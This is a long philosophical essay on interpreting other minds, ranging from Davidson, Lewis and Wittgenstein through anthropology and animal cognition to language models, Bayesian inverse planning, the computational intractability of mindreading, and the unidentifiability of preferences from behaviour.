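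Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* describes the interpreter's evidence as which sentences a speaker holds true, or would prefer to be true, in which circumstances. She can often tell that he holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. She then assumes that most of the sentences he holds true are true, judging by what she herself believes. If he holds "Es regnet" true when rain is falling near him and not otherwise, she conjectures that the sentence is true exactly when it is raining near him. She uses many such conjectures to build a theory of how each word contributes to the truth of the sentences it occurs in, so that she can also interpret sentences he has never uttered. She can say where he is mistaken only once most of this is in place.

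Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allows far more evidence. He asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes, wants and means. These include the masses and charges of Karl's particles, the fields around him, his physical history, and facts about what causes what. In effect, Lewis starts with what Nozick's Martians know. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would make raising it reasonable. The interpreter then uses Karl's beliefs and desires about speech to work out what his sentences mean, assuming he is generally truthful.

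In "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis considers how to work out what a man named Karl believes and wants from the physical facts about him. Even someone who knew the position of every particle in Karl's body would also need a premise about how he resembles us. Lewis assumes that Karl believes and wants what we would in his place, given that he learns from experience as we do and shares our most basic values. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concedes that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since there are others of Karl's kind.

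### Charity and humanity

In philosophy, the principle of charity is the assumption that a speaker is mostly right and rational. Richard Grandy proposed an alternative in 1973, the principle of humanity. According to Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*, an interpreter following this principle assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality, and attributes to the speaker the beliefs and desires she supposes she would have in the same circumstances.

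The principles usually lead to the same interpretation, because people are usually right about ordinary things. They differ where an ordinary person would make a mistake. Suppose some fishermen use the word "talu" for cod, herring and sharks, and also shout it when a whale surfaces in the distance. None of them has ever seen a whale up close. They are wrong about the whale if "talu" means "fish", but right if it means "fish or whale". An interpreter who wanted to make as many of their beliefs true as possible would choose "fish or whale". An interpreter following the principle of humanity would choose "fish", since anyone who had seen only what the fishermen have seen would probably take a whale for one. If a whale later washes ashore and the fishermen look it over and say it isn't a talu, the word probably meant "fish".

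Davidson applied charity less mechanically, leaving room for errors that an interpreter can explain. But the interpreter still has to decide which errors those are, and the natural way is to ask whether she might have made them herself. In *Knowledge and Content*, Siantonas (2023) reviews the history of these principles and concludes that a good interpretation portrays people as believing well, which isn't always the same as believing truly. The fishermen, for example, drew a reasonable conclusion from a distant shape.

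The principle of humanity again makes interpretation depend on the interpreter's likeness to the people she interprets. An interpreter who asks what she would think if she were one of the fishermen is using her own mind much as simulation theorists say people do. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a passage in which Dennett calls this the projective approach and contrasts it with the normative approach of attributing the attitudes a creature ought to have. The projective approach works for us because we are interpreting our own kind, but a Martian who followed it strictly would interpret us badly. If Martians can hear a whale's lungs from a mile away, he will suppose that the fishermen know it isn't a fish. He would need to find out what a human being would think in those circumstances and attribute that instead.

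Fodor and Lepore raise another difficulty for projection. In their example, a three-year-old hears his father going on about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone from sentences whose truth also depends on the facts. The child thinks, surely rightly, that his father has beliefs about this that he himself doesn't understand and couldn't express. But if "my father believes that" meant "my father is in the state that would make me say so", the child's thought would contradict itself. This is a good objection to projection as an account of what it means to attribute a belief, but projecting may still be how people usually work out which belief to attribute.

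### People who are not ideally rational

Charity has the opposite weakness. Goldman objected that people do not treat one another as ideally rational. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that followed from her beliefs and would never contradict herself. Nobody expects a friend who knows the rules of chess to know whether White can force a win, though the rules determine the answer. People also easily attribute inconsistent beliefs to one another. An author may believe each sentence in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, because books usually do. Readers can understand her even though her beliefs can't all be true.

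Dennett can reply that he only starts from the ideal of rationality and revises it downward, but he can't work out from the ideal alone where to revise it. People can usually follow a short chain of reasoning but get lost in a long one, and they mind missing a flight by five minutes more than missing it by thirty. A human interpreter can often predict such things from her own failings, while an outside predictor would need information about human failings. Stich complains of Dennett's "infatuation with idealized rationality" and thinks the notion of an intentional system would be more useful without it.

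An observer can notice a regular fault without sharing it. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out that someone who notices that an alarm clock runs slow can still predict when it will ring, without knowing what is inside it. He thought that one could often predict human malfunctions too, as the result of false beliefs or of stubbornly pursuing a lesser goal at the expense of a main one.

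It is also unclear whether interpreters must assume rationality. Dennett defends the assumption partly on evolutionary grounds, since creatures with mostly false beliefs would not have done well. Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always so. They add that even if evolution did make our beliefs mostly true, this fact about our history can't show that attributing beliefs requires the assumption. McGinn (1986) argues in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if Davidson were right about charity, nobody could even raise the traditional doubts about the external world or other minds, a consequence he finds absurd. Despite these objections, charity still seems to me a good first guess, and that may be all an interpreter needs.

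### What an interpreter has to assume

Anyone interpreting a mind has to make assumptions, because without limits on which beliefs and desires they may attribute to it, some set will fit any behavior. Even a lectern could be said to stay still because it wants to remain where it is. Researchers who infer goals from choices face a mathematical version of this problem, because a strange choice may reflect either a strange goal or poor reasoning.

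The assumptions needn't be distinctively human, though. Dennett imagines explorers who land on a distant planet and find things that move about, multiply, decay and react to events, but are otherwise as unlike human beings as one pleases. If natural selection has shaped them, the explorers can work out what threatens and what helps creatures with that constitution, and from this which goals and which information would serve them. They can then attribute beliefs and desires and start predicting. Dennett says that all they carry over from the human case is rationality, perception and action, and the perception might work by radar. (Davidson went further and argued that we could make no sense of a language that we couldn't translate at all.)

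A Martian could interpret us in the same way, and he could probably work out why people look for food and get out of the rain. To understand why Ruth minds so much about missing a wedding, he would need to know a good deal about human beings in particular. He could treat "human beings take distant whales for fish" or "human beings hate to miss weddings" as hypotheses and test them on many people, which is one reason it matters that Karl has others of his kind. Dennett borrows a comparison with code-breaking from McCarthy: the longer the coded text, the smaller the chance that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both work. Dennett thinks that, for creatures as complex as human beings, the chance that radically different interpretations will fit equally well is negligible in practice.

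Smaller disagreements could still last. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella, and each predicts her well but imperfectly. Davidson would compare their interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett rejects this comparison because Brown and Jones will sometimes make different predictions. Brown might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that if their records are equally good over the long run, there may be no deeper fact about which of them was right about her beliefs.

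Most people would feel that Brown had understood Ella and Jones hadn't. Dennett can say that this reflects what people care about, and that the choice between two such patterns is a practical one. If so, an interpreter's likeness to humans matters here as well. A Martian who counted every wrong prediction equally would have no reason to prefer Brown's interpretation to Jones's, unless he had learned that a death matters more to humans than a dinner order.

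Unlike the Martians, who can only watch from a distance, Quine's linguist can live with the people she is studying, eat what they eat, and let them correct her when she gets a word wrong. Some philosophers think she couldn't really understand them any other way.

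## Whether understanding needs a shared way of life

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people can understand one another's words only because they share a great deal besides words. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he called this background a form of life. People who use the word "pain" also flinch, cry out, comfort the injured and get annoyed with anyone who is faking. Children learn the word amid these reactions, and without them no definition could give the word the use it has. Wittgenstein also imagined an explorer in a country whose language she doesn't know, and asked when she could say that the people there were giving or obeying orders. He answered that she would have to rely on the behavior human beings have in common.

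Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" only a few times and never defined it. Moyal-Sharrock notes that he once wrote that forms of life are what we have to accept, and that in a variant of the same sentence he wrote "facts" instead. Some scholars think he meant what all human beings share by nature, and others think he meant a culture. On the biological reading, an English anthropologist and an African farmer share a form of life, and only something like a Martian or a machine would be outside it. On the cultural reading, the anthropologist is also outside the farmer's form of life.

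### The lion that could talk

Wittgenstein's most famous remark on the subject is "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Hanjo Glock takes it to mean that if lions had a language of growls and roars, we could never learn it, because their lives and behavior are too unlike ours. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think that no noise a lion made would count as speech, so the talking lion in a fairy tale is really a human being in a lion's shape.

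On the other reading, we could understand the lion's words and still not understand the lion. Schroeder (2018) defends this reading in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* by putting the remark back in context. Wittgenstein wrote that we couldn't understand the lion, not that we couldn't understand its language. He also held that we wouldn't call noises a language if we couldn't learn to understand them, which makes an unlearnable lion language a contradiction. In one manuscript he goes straight on to say that we might not understand even a person who expressed everything that was "within him". A male lion that takes over a pride kills the cubs his predecessor fathered, and we would find him just as strange if he told us in English that he was about to do it.

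Shortly before the lion remark, Wittgenstein describes a traveler who has mastered the language of a strange country and still doesn't understand the people. Schroeder's account of what Wittgenstein meant seems to be the better one, but if it is right, the lion remark is poor evidence that a very different mind could not predict us. Wittgenstein asked whether a stranger puzzles us because we can't foresee his reactions, and suggested that with experience we might foresee them and still not be able to "follow" him. Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever someone says "mattress", and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". Anyone who has seen this happen a couple of times can predict what the salesman will do.

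In this case the observer doesn't see the point of what the salesman does. But the Englishwomen presumably had sensible aims and pursued them sensibly, so Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein must have lacked something else, an affinity in taste and feeling. Someone who finds a slightly bawdy joke childish may know that it is a joke, and even who will laugh, without being able to play along. Understanding people in this demanding sense means being able to imagine doing what they do.

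A machine with none of our inclinations could not understand us in that sense, almost by definition. Whether that matters depends on what the understanding is for. Affinity also helps people predict one another, since a person who shares a friend's sense of humor can usually tell whether a new joke will amuse him. An outsider would have to learn the friend's taste from many jokes, and might still misjudge a new kind of joke.

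### Witches and emperors

In a 1937 book, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa explained most misfortunes by witchcraft. If a granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they used witchcraft to explain why it fell while those people were underneath. To find out who was responsible, they gave a chicken poison while asking a question, and took the chicken's death or survival as the answer.

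Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned well from false premises, but he also noticed what looked like a contradiction. Azande believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father and that examining his corpse can reveal it. If one man was proven to be a witch, every man in his male line should have been one too, but nobody drew this conclusion. The Azande could see the argument when Evans-Pritchard put it to them. He attributed their indifference to a lack of theoretical interest in the subject.

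The philosopher Peter Winch objected in 1964 that Evans-Pritchard was judging Zande practice by the standards of science, which belong to a different way of life. Asking whether witchcraft fits the facts assumes that it is a theory for explaining and controlling events. Winch thought Zande practice was closer to prayer, and that the rites helped the Azande come to terms with the possibility that their crops would fail whatever they did. On this view, a European who presses the contradiction in Zande beliefs doesn't understand what the practice is for, and so doesn't know what would count as a mistake in it. He can learn this only by extending his own ideas. Winch thought he could start from birth, death and sex, which every society has to deal with somehow.

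Winch may have gone too far, because the Azande did care whether the oracle's answers were true. They tested an answer by putting the question the other way round to a second chicken, and had explanations ready when the two results conflicted, such as a bad batch of poison. Evans-Pritchard also knew very well how the practice worked. He kept a supply of the poison, ran his own household by the oracle's decisions, and reported that this was as satisfactory a way as any other he knew. He could presumably have predicted when a Zande neighbor would consult the oracle and how the neighbor would act on the answer. Winch took his facts about the Azande from Evans-Pritchard's book, so Evans-Pritchard recorded enough for a critic to work from, whatever he lacked.

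R. G. Collingwood, a philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain, thought an outsider instead needs to rethink the other person's thoughts. Davies names him as a forerunner of simulation theory, from a time when philosophers were arguing over whether the methods of natural science suit the study of history. In *The Idea of History* (1946), Collingwood considers a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. Besides translating the words, the historian has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the ways of dealing with it, and work through the reasons for choosing this one. Collingwood held that historical knowledge consists in rethinking past thoughts for oneself in this way. Someone who had all the documents but didn't think the problem through would know only the outside of events, for instance that Caesar crossed a river with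 some soldiers, but not that he was defying the law of the Republic.

On Collingwood's account of re-enactment, we can think through one of Euclid's proofs just as Euclid did, but we will never know how the flowers smelled in Epicurus's garden. A historian of Rome needs to know about Roman law and politics and be able to reason about them, which is close to what Heal later called co-cognition, but he doesn't need to live like a Roman. Winch would add that the Romans may have had a different idea of what counts as a good reason, in which case the historian's own reasoning could mislead him. But a historian can find out about that too, as Winch did about the Azande.

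### What it is like and what it will do

Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* is about the kind of thing that Collingwood thought was out of reach. Many bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences and argues that we can't know what it is like to be one. A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He can imagine only from his own experience, and none of it resembles perceiving the world by echoes. Learning more about the bat's brain doesn't help, because creatures with any senses could discover facts about brains, while facts about an experience are accessible only to those who can take up the point of view of the one having it.

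None of this makes bats hard to predict. A biologist can predict that a hunting bat will call faster and faster as it closes in on an insect, and can estimate the thinnest wire it will detect in the dark. Nagel compares us with Martians who find human experience as inconceivable as we find a bat's. They would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing it was like to be us, but they might still predict us well. For example, a Martian who had never felt pain could learn that people with a toothache call the dentist.

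He might do worse at predicting which of two unfamiliar pains people would choose to avoid, since a human could try both and see. Psychologists can test that sort of question, because some people lack experiences that most others have.

### How far translation can fail

If forms of life could differ without limit, there might be people, or Martians, whose language we could never translate. Davidson denied this in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). His targets were writers who held that speakers of different languages may live in different conceptual worlds. He remarked that one of them, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, used English to convey how alien the outlook of the Hopi was. Davidson's main argument goes roughly as follows:

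1. To treat a creature's noises as a language, we have to suppose that many of them state something true.
2. Our best understanding of what it is for a sentence in another language to be true comes from pairing it with a sentence of our own that states when it is true.
3. So we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but that we could not translate at all.

Nagel later objected that Davidson's argument makes reality depend too much on what we happen to be able to think. He imagined people who stop developing mentally at the age of nine and can never understand Maxwell's equations. A philosopher among them who argued as Davidson does would wrongly conclude that the rest of us were saying nothing intelligible when we discussed the equations. In the same way, there may be beings who understand things that we never could.

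Even if Davidson's argument works, it rules out only a complete failure of translation. He also discusses partial failure, arguing that nothing in general forces us to say that a speaker's concepts differ from ours when we could say instead that his beliefs do. Suppose a friend sees a ketch and calls it a "yawl", which also has two masts but with the smaller one in a different place. He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. Davidson's argument affects how we should describe partial failures, but it leaves open how many there are and how badly they might mislead someone. A visitor could translate most of what people say and still not understand the rest.

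Linguists sometimes learn a language without an interpreter. The American linguist Kenneth Pike used to demonstrate this on stage with a speaker of a language he didn't know. He would hold up a leaf, then two leaves, then drop one, and write down what the speaker said. In about an hour he could usually produce simple sentences and explain some of the grammar. Daniel Everett began living among the Pirahã in the Brazilian Amazon in the late 1970s, when they spoke almost no Portuguese, and eventually became fluent in their language. Other linguists dispute some of his claims about its grammar, but not his ability to speak it.

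Everett's 2008 book about the Pirahã opens one morning with the whole village gathered on the riverbank. They told him that a spirit called Xigagaí was standing on the opposite beach, shouting at them. Everett and his young daughter looked and saw an empty beach. He understood the sentence, and could no doubt have guessed what the Pirahã would do next, but he was like Wittgenstein's traveler, who knows a country's language but does not understand its people.

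Pike and Everett succeeded without a shared language, but they shared human bodies and habits with the speakers. When Pike held up a leaf, the speaker took him to be asking about the leaf, not his hand or the color green. A learner who didn't share these habits of attention would have to discover them first.

### Reasons that hold only in places

An animal's understanding can be patchy. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley describes an experiment by the psychologist Sarah Boysen with a chimpanzee called Sheba. Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of candies, one fuller than the other. Whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimp, and Sheba got the other dish's candies. She kept pointing to the fuller one. When Boysen replaced the candies with numerals, which Sheba already knew, Sheba began pointing to the smaller number without further training, and so got the larger reward. When Boysen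 brought back the candies, Sheba went back to pointing to the fuller dish.

Hurley suggests that Sheba had a reason for acting that was available to her in one setting and not in the other. She describes animals as having "islands of practical rationality". A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that Sheba just couldn't stop herself from reaching for more food. Three of the five chimps did as well with a numeral next to real candies as with two numerals, though candies would presumably be even more tempting next to something inedible. Hurley says her argument requires only that such islands are possible.

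An adult who imagined herself in Sheba's place would probably have predicted the candy trials wrongly, because adults see the trick at once. Boysen found out what Sheba would do by watching her. Human reasoning is uneven too. In a well-known test by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, but 90 to 95 percent get it wrong, including people with training in logic. They do much better with rules of the same form about meeting a requirement before taking a benefit, which they can check by looking for cheats. A Martian who had watched us catch cheats would expect us to do better on the card test than we do.

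In Hurley's view, simulation has the same limitation, because what one can simulate is more or less tied to what one can do. Chimps compete for food naturally but may not cooperate over it. In one experiment, low-ranking chimps went more often for food that a dominant rival had not seen being hidden, which suggests they took account of what the rival knew. In another, chimps watched someone switch boxes while a helpful human was away, but they still followed his advice when he came back and pointed to the wrong one. Hurley suggests that the difference between competing and cooperating may explain these results. If she is right, a mind that understands others by simulating them depends more on sharing their way of life than a mind that collects information about them, though the second kind still needs a source for that information.

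### Systems trained on human writing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text. They are a harder case than lions or Martians because nearly all their training text comes from human life. Philosophers who have applied Wittgenstein to these models disagree about whether this makes them participants in human life.

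Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from merely producing results that fit it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that following a rule requires a place among people who can challenge, correct and sanction one another. If a woman tells her neighbor that the ferry is running and it isn't, he can complain, and he will be slower to believe her next time. When a language model makes the same mistake, only its users can judge the answer wrong, and only people are responsible for what happens. Fenoglio says no behavioral test could show that a model has such a place, because having one isn't an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine one.

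*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats language models as systems that people use within linguistic practices, and argues that a model's apparent grasp of meaning is inherited from the people who wrote the text. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* draws a related distinction between context, which includes the world people live in, and "co-text", the numerical relations a model computes between pieces of text.

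Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that a common objection to language models, that a system can't give words meaning by connecting them only with other words, depends on questionable theories of meaning. If meaning is use, a model that has learned from human feedback how to use words acceptably is already taking part in some of our practices. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, reaches the more qualified conclusion that models are sensitive to the norms of conversation but can't commit to a claim in a way that lets others hold them accountable for it. When a model writes that the capital of France is Paris, people plan trips based on it, infer that Paris is in France, and can challenge it, and the model adjusts its answers when they do. Leighton also notes that a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie doesn't have very sophisticated intentions about her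 listener either.

Leighton and Fenoglio mostly agree about what the models do but disagree about what a speaker has to be. The talk abstract *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* proposes that there are two language-games, one in which a model's output counts as speech and one in which it doesn't, and that neither is more correct. That may be right about the word "speech". Fenoglio's conditions would keep a model out of the human form of life however capable it became, so they give no reason to expect it to predict people badly. Leighton's conclusion also gives little reason to expect it to predict them well, because a model could keep a conversation going smoothly without knowing what the other person would do next.

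Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, offers an anecdote that comes closer to a test. He asked ChatGPT for songs with what he calls "melancholic euphoria", giving a Stereolab song as an example. Version 3.5 described the quality vaguely and suggested Radiohead's "Karma Police", which he thought missed the point. A later version, 4o, made fewer odd suggestions and occasionally named songs already on his playlist, but it never surprised him with something new that was exactly right. Beran thinks that talk between friends about such things also has gaps, which friends get across because they trust each other and keep trying. He doesn't attribute the difference between ChatGPT and a friend to anything missing in the machine, though one might read it as a lack of the affinity Schroeder describes.

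He also suspects that the request was partly unfair. He couldn't define "melancholic euphoria" and wasn't sure that anyone else's description would have satisfied him. To that extent, a predictor who shared his whole way of life might have done no better, because nothing he had said or done settled which songs would count. Anyone who tries to work out a mind from its behavior can run into the same difficulty, and for goals and choices, mathematicians have worked out exactly when it arises.

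## What mathematics says about inferring minds from behavior

When Ruth leaves her house on Friday morning, a neighbor wonders where she is going. She may want to ask the man with the boat for a ride, or she may be going to the post office, as she does most mornings. Ruth chose her actions to achieve a goal, and the neighbor has to infer the goal from her actions. This inference is called inverse planning, and cognitive scientists usually describe it with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising the probability of a guess given new evidence.

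### A walk with two possible goals

For goals, the rule is:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that Ruth has a certain goal, given what she has done so far. It is proportional to the probability that she would do those things if she had that goal, times the prior, which is the probability the neighbor gave the goal before Ruth set out.

Suppose the neighbor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Ruth is going to the post office and a 20 percent chance that she is going to the boat owner's house. At a fork, she takes the coast path, which is the short way to the boat owner's house but a detour to the post office. Someone going to the boat owner's house would take it 90 percent of the time, and someone going to the post office only 10 percent. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of taking the coast path gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18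 for the boat owner's house and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the post office. Dividing each result by their sum gives 69 percent for the boat owner's house and 31 percent for the post office. If Ruth stays on the coast path at a second fork of the same kind, the probability that she is going to the boat owner's house rises to 95 percent.

The figures of 90 and 10 percent have to come from a model of how people plan. In the model used in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), each step carries a penalty, and the agent tends, but not always, to choose the route with the lower total. A number called beta sets how reliably it does so. If the wrong path adds ten minutes and beta is 0.22 per minute, the agent takes the shorter path about 90 percent of the time. If the neighbor thinks of Ruth as a wanderer and sets beta at 0.05, the figure falls to 62 percent. After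 the first fork, he should then still think that she is probably going to the post office and give the boat owner only a 29 percent chance. The same walk can therefore support opposite conclusions about Ruth's goal, depending on how efficient the neighbor takes her to be.

### How closely the formula matches people

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this pattern. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and believed it was a member of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, 16 people saw the dot pause partway and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In some mazes the wall had a gap. When the dot went around such a wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall, evidently because a dot with that goal would have used the gap.

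In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they saw complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The researchers compared several assumptions about goals, along with a rule of thumb that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved toward. The numbers are correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

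| Assumption about the dot | Goal partway | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but the rule of thumb did almost as well in the first experiment. It failed mainly where the dot's latest steps were ambiguous but its whole path was clear. No single assumption about goals fit best in all three experiments. The researchers had to supply the candidate assumptions, and they fitted parameters such as beta to the participants' own ratings.

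A later study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), added beliefs. It showed people a student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck from his office, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find a Mexican truck around the corner, although none appears. The program reaches the same conclusion by finding which combinations of beliefs and desires would make his walk sensible.

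Across 73 such scenes, the program's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Versions that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, or that put no penalty on walking, could not predict the belief ratings at all. A rule based only on the direction of movement matched the belief ratings about as well as the full program did (0.77), but did much worse on desires. In a second experiment, people watched someone search for three hidden food carts and inferred where the carts were. The program's answers correlated with theirs at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule.

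This is good evidence that, in small worlds, a program can attribute beliefs and desires much as people do, using only a description of the scene and a model of rational planning. It is weaker evidence about how people do it because, as Gordon pointed out, the results would look the same if people were running their own planning in reverse. The correlations also measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about the person observed. And the researchers left out five of the original 78 scenes because they showed behavior no rational agent would produce, though people behave that way fairly often.

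### Why the search gets out of hand

The neighbor had two goals to compare, and the mazes had three. In ordinary life, people have many more possible goals and pursue several at once. Ruth may or may not want to get to the wedding, avoid the boat owner because she owes him money, keep her shoes dry, or be seen at the harbor. Thirty such yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers, and each further question doubles the number.

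A problem with many combinations isn't necessarily hard, since there may be a shortcut. Computer scientists can show that a shortcut is very unlikely by proving that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly. One of these is deciding whether a salesperson can visit every city on a list without exceeding a certain distance. A method counts as fast if its running time grows as some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square. The known methods for NP-hard problems take time that grows much faster, often doubling with each item added. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares these growth rates at a hundred thousand steps per second. A problem of size 100 takes a tenth of a second if the time grows as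 the square, and about 4 × 10^17 years if it doubles with each item. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but almost all computer scientists believe it.

Mark Blokpoel and colleagues proved that inverse planning is NP-hard in general. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues extended the result to cases where the other person is trying to get a message across. The proofs concern the problem itself, so they apply to any method of solving it, whether in a brain or a machine. Faster hardware helps little. If each additional yes-or-no question doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more questions in the same time.

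People who settle for a good explanation instead of the best one may still face an intractable problem. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, explain that finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, point out that "approximate" could also mean an answer that resembles the best one, or one that is very likely to be the best. For the last meaning, they examine a method that randomly samples possible values for the unobserved background facts, finds the best explanation under each sample, and takes a majority vote. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of background facts.

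These results concern the worst case, and many cases may still be easy. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) explain in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that the traveling salesperson problem is almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle, and stays fairly easy if only a few lie inside it. One can therefore ask which features of a social situation make inferring minds easier in a similar way.

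Blokpoel and colleagues found that inverse planning can stay fast even when there is a great deal of other information to consider. This requires that each goal have only a few possible values, as yes-or-no goals do, and that either the person has few goals at once or one explanation is much more probable than the rest. It doesn't help if the observer sees only a few actions or if the person has few actions to choose from. The majority vote also becomes manageable under certain conditions, one of which is that the background facts rarely change which explanation is best. Heal doubted something close to this when she argued that almost anything might be relevant to what someone thinks.

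People find it hard to follow nested beliefs, such as what Ayla thinks Murat believes about Ruth, but the depth of nesting does not fully explain why reasoning about minds is computationally hard. Van de Pol and colleagues proved that, in one formal logic of belief, updating beliefs about beliefs is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems above, and that limiting the depth of nesting does not remove the difficulty.

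### People who make themselves readable

People do read one another quickly, so the situations they face must usually be among the easy ones. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has proposed that people make these situations easy through what he calls mindshaping. They imitate each other, teach their children the accepted way to do things, and punish those who depart from it. After generations of this, members of a community behave in similar ways for similar reasons, so they have less to work out when they read one another.

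Zeppi and Blokpoel checked the mindshaping proposal against the mathematical results and found that it holds only in part. Customs and rituals might limit how many goals a person pursues at once, and teaching might make it clearer which goal goes with which behavior. Both restrictions would help, but neither is enough unless each goal also has few possible values, and no known form of mindshaping ensures that. Shared intentions aren't enough either, because the shared set could still be enormous.

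People can also make an action easy to understand. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a sender who imagines how the receiver will interpret a gesture before making it. If Ruth wants the boat owner to understand her from a distance, she might point at his boat, then at the mainland. But a clear gesture doesn't make his task easy if she may be doing several other things at the same time for other reasons, because he then has to consider every combination of those reasons as well.

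Mindshaping could also help an outsider, since a custom that makes behavior predictable does so for anyone who knows the custom. But the outsider would first have to learn it. A visitor who has never seen a school might not know what a student means by raising a hand.

### Whether simulating avoids the search

The proofs apply to a person who simulates others as much as to a machine, even though he can use his own ability to plan instead of calculating how they plan. Simulation supplies only one of the two factors in Bayes' rule. The neighbor can imagine wanting a ride on the boat and notice that he would take the coast path, which gives him the probability of the action if Ruth has that goal. He still has to decide which goals to imagine, and if there are a billion combinations he can't try them all.

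Being like Ruth does help the neighbor in other ways. He can begin by imagining what he would want in her place, and if that guess is usually right, he will seldom need to search. His own desires are a good prior. He can also use his own planning to predict hers. Finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, as Baker and colleagues note in the 2017 study, so Ruth must be using shortcuts, and the neighbor's are probably much like hers. An outsider that planned better than Ruth would have to work out which shortcuts she takes.

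These are real advantages, but an outsider could acquire both through information. It could learn what people usually want in a given situation by watching many of them, and how far ahead they usually think. Some evidence suggests that assuming a limited planner even makes the calculation easier, because an observer can revise a few guesses as the person acts instead of considering every complete plan in advance.

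### One habit, three explanations

Even with unlimited computing power, an outsider couldn't work out from behavior alone both what someone wants and how well she pursues it. The neighbor's conclusion about Ruth's walk, for example, depended on how efficient he took her to be.

Take a man who always picks tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. Among the possible explanations are these:

- He prefers tea, and he chooses what he prefers.
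- He prefers coffee, and he is perversely irrational, so that he always chooses what he likes less.
- He doesn't care which he gets, and he takes tea out of habit.

Each explanation implies that the man will take tea every time, so his choices are equally probable under all of them. By Bayes' rule, seeing him take even a thousand cups should not change the neighbor's opinion about which explanation is right. But someone who wants to do the man a favor should get him tea if the first explanation is right, coffee if the second is, and either if the third is.

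If the man walks to the shop when the tea runs out, that counts against a simple habit of reaching for the nearest teapot. But a more elaborate habit could include the walk, and someone who believes the man is perverse could say he goes to the shop because he hates tea. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that such alternative explanations always exist, even for an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer can attribute any policy to a perfectly rational agent whose only desire is to act in just that way, to an agent that has the opposite desire and always acts against it, or to an agent that would act that way whatever it wanted.

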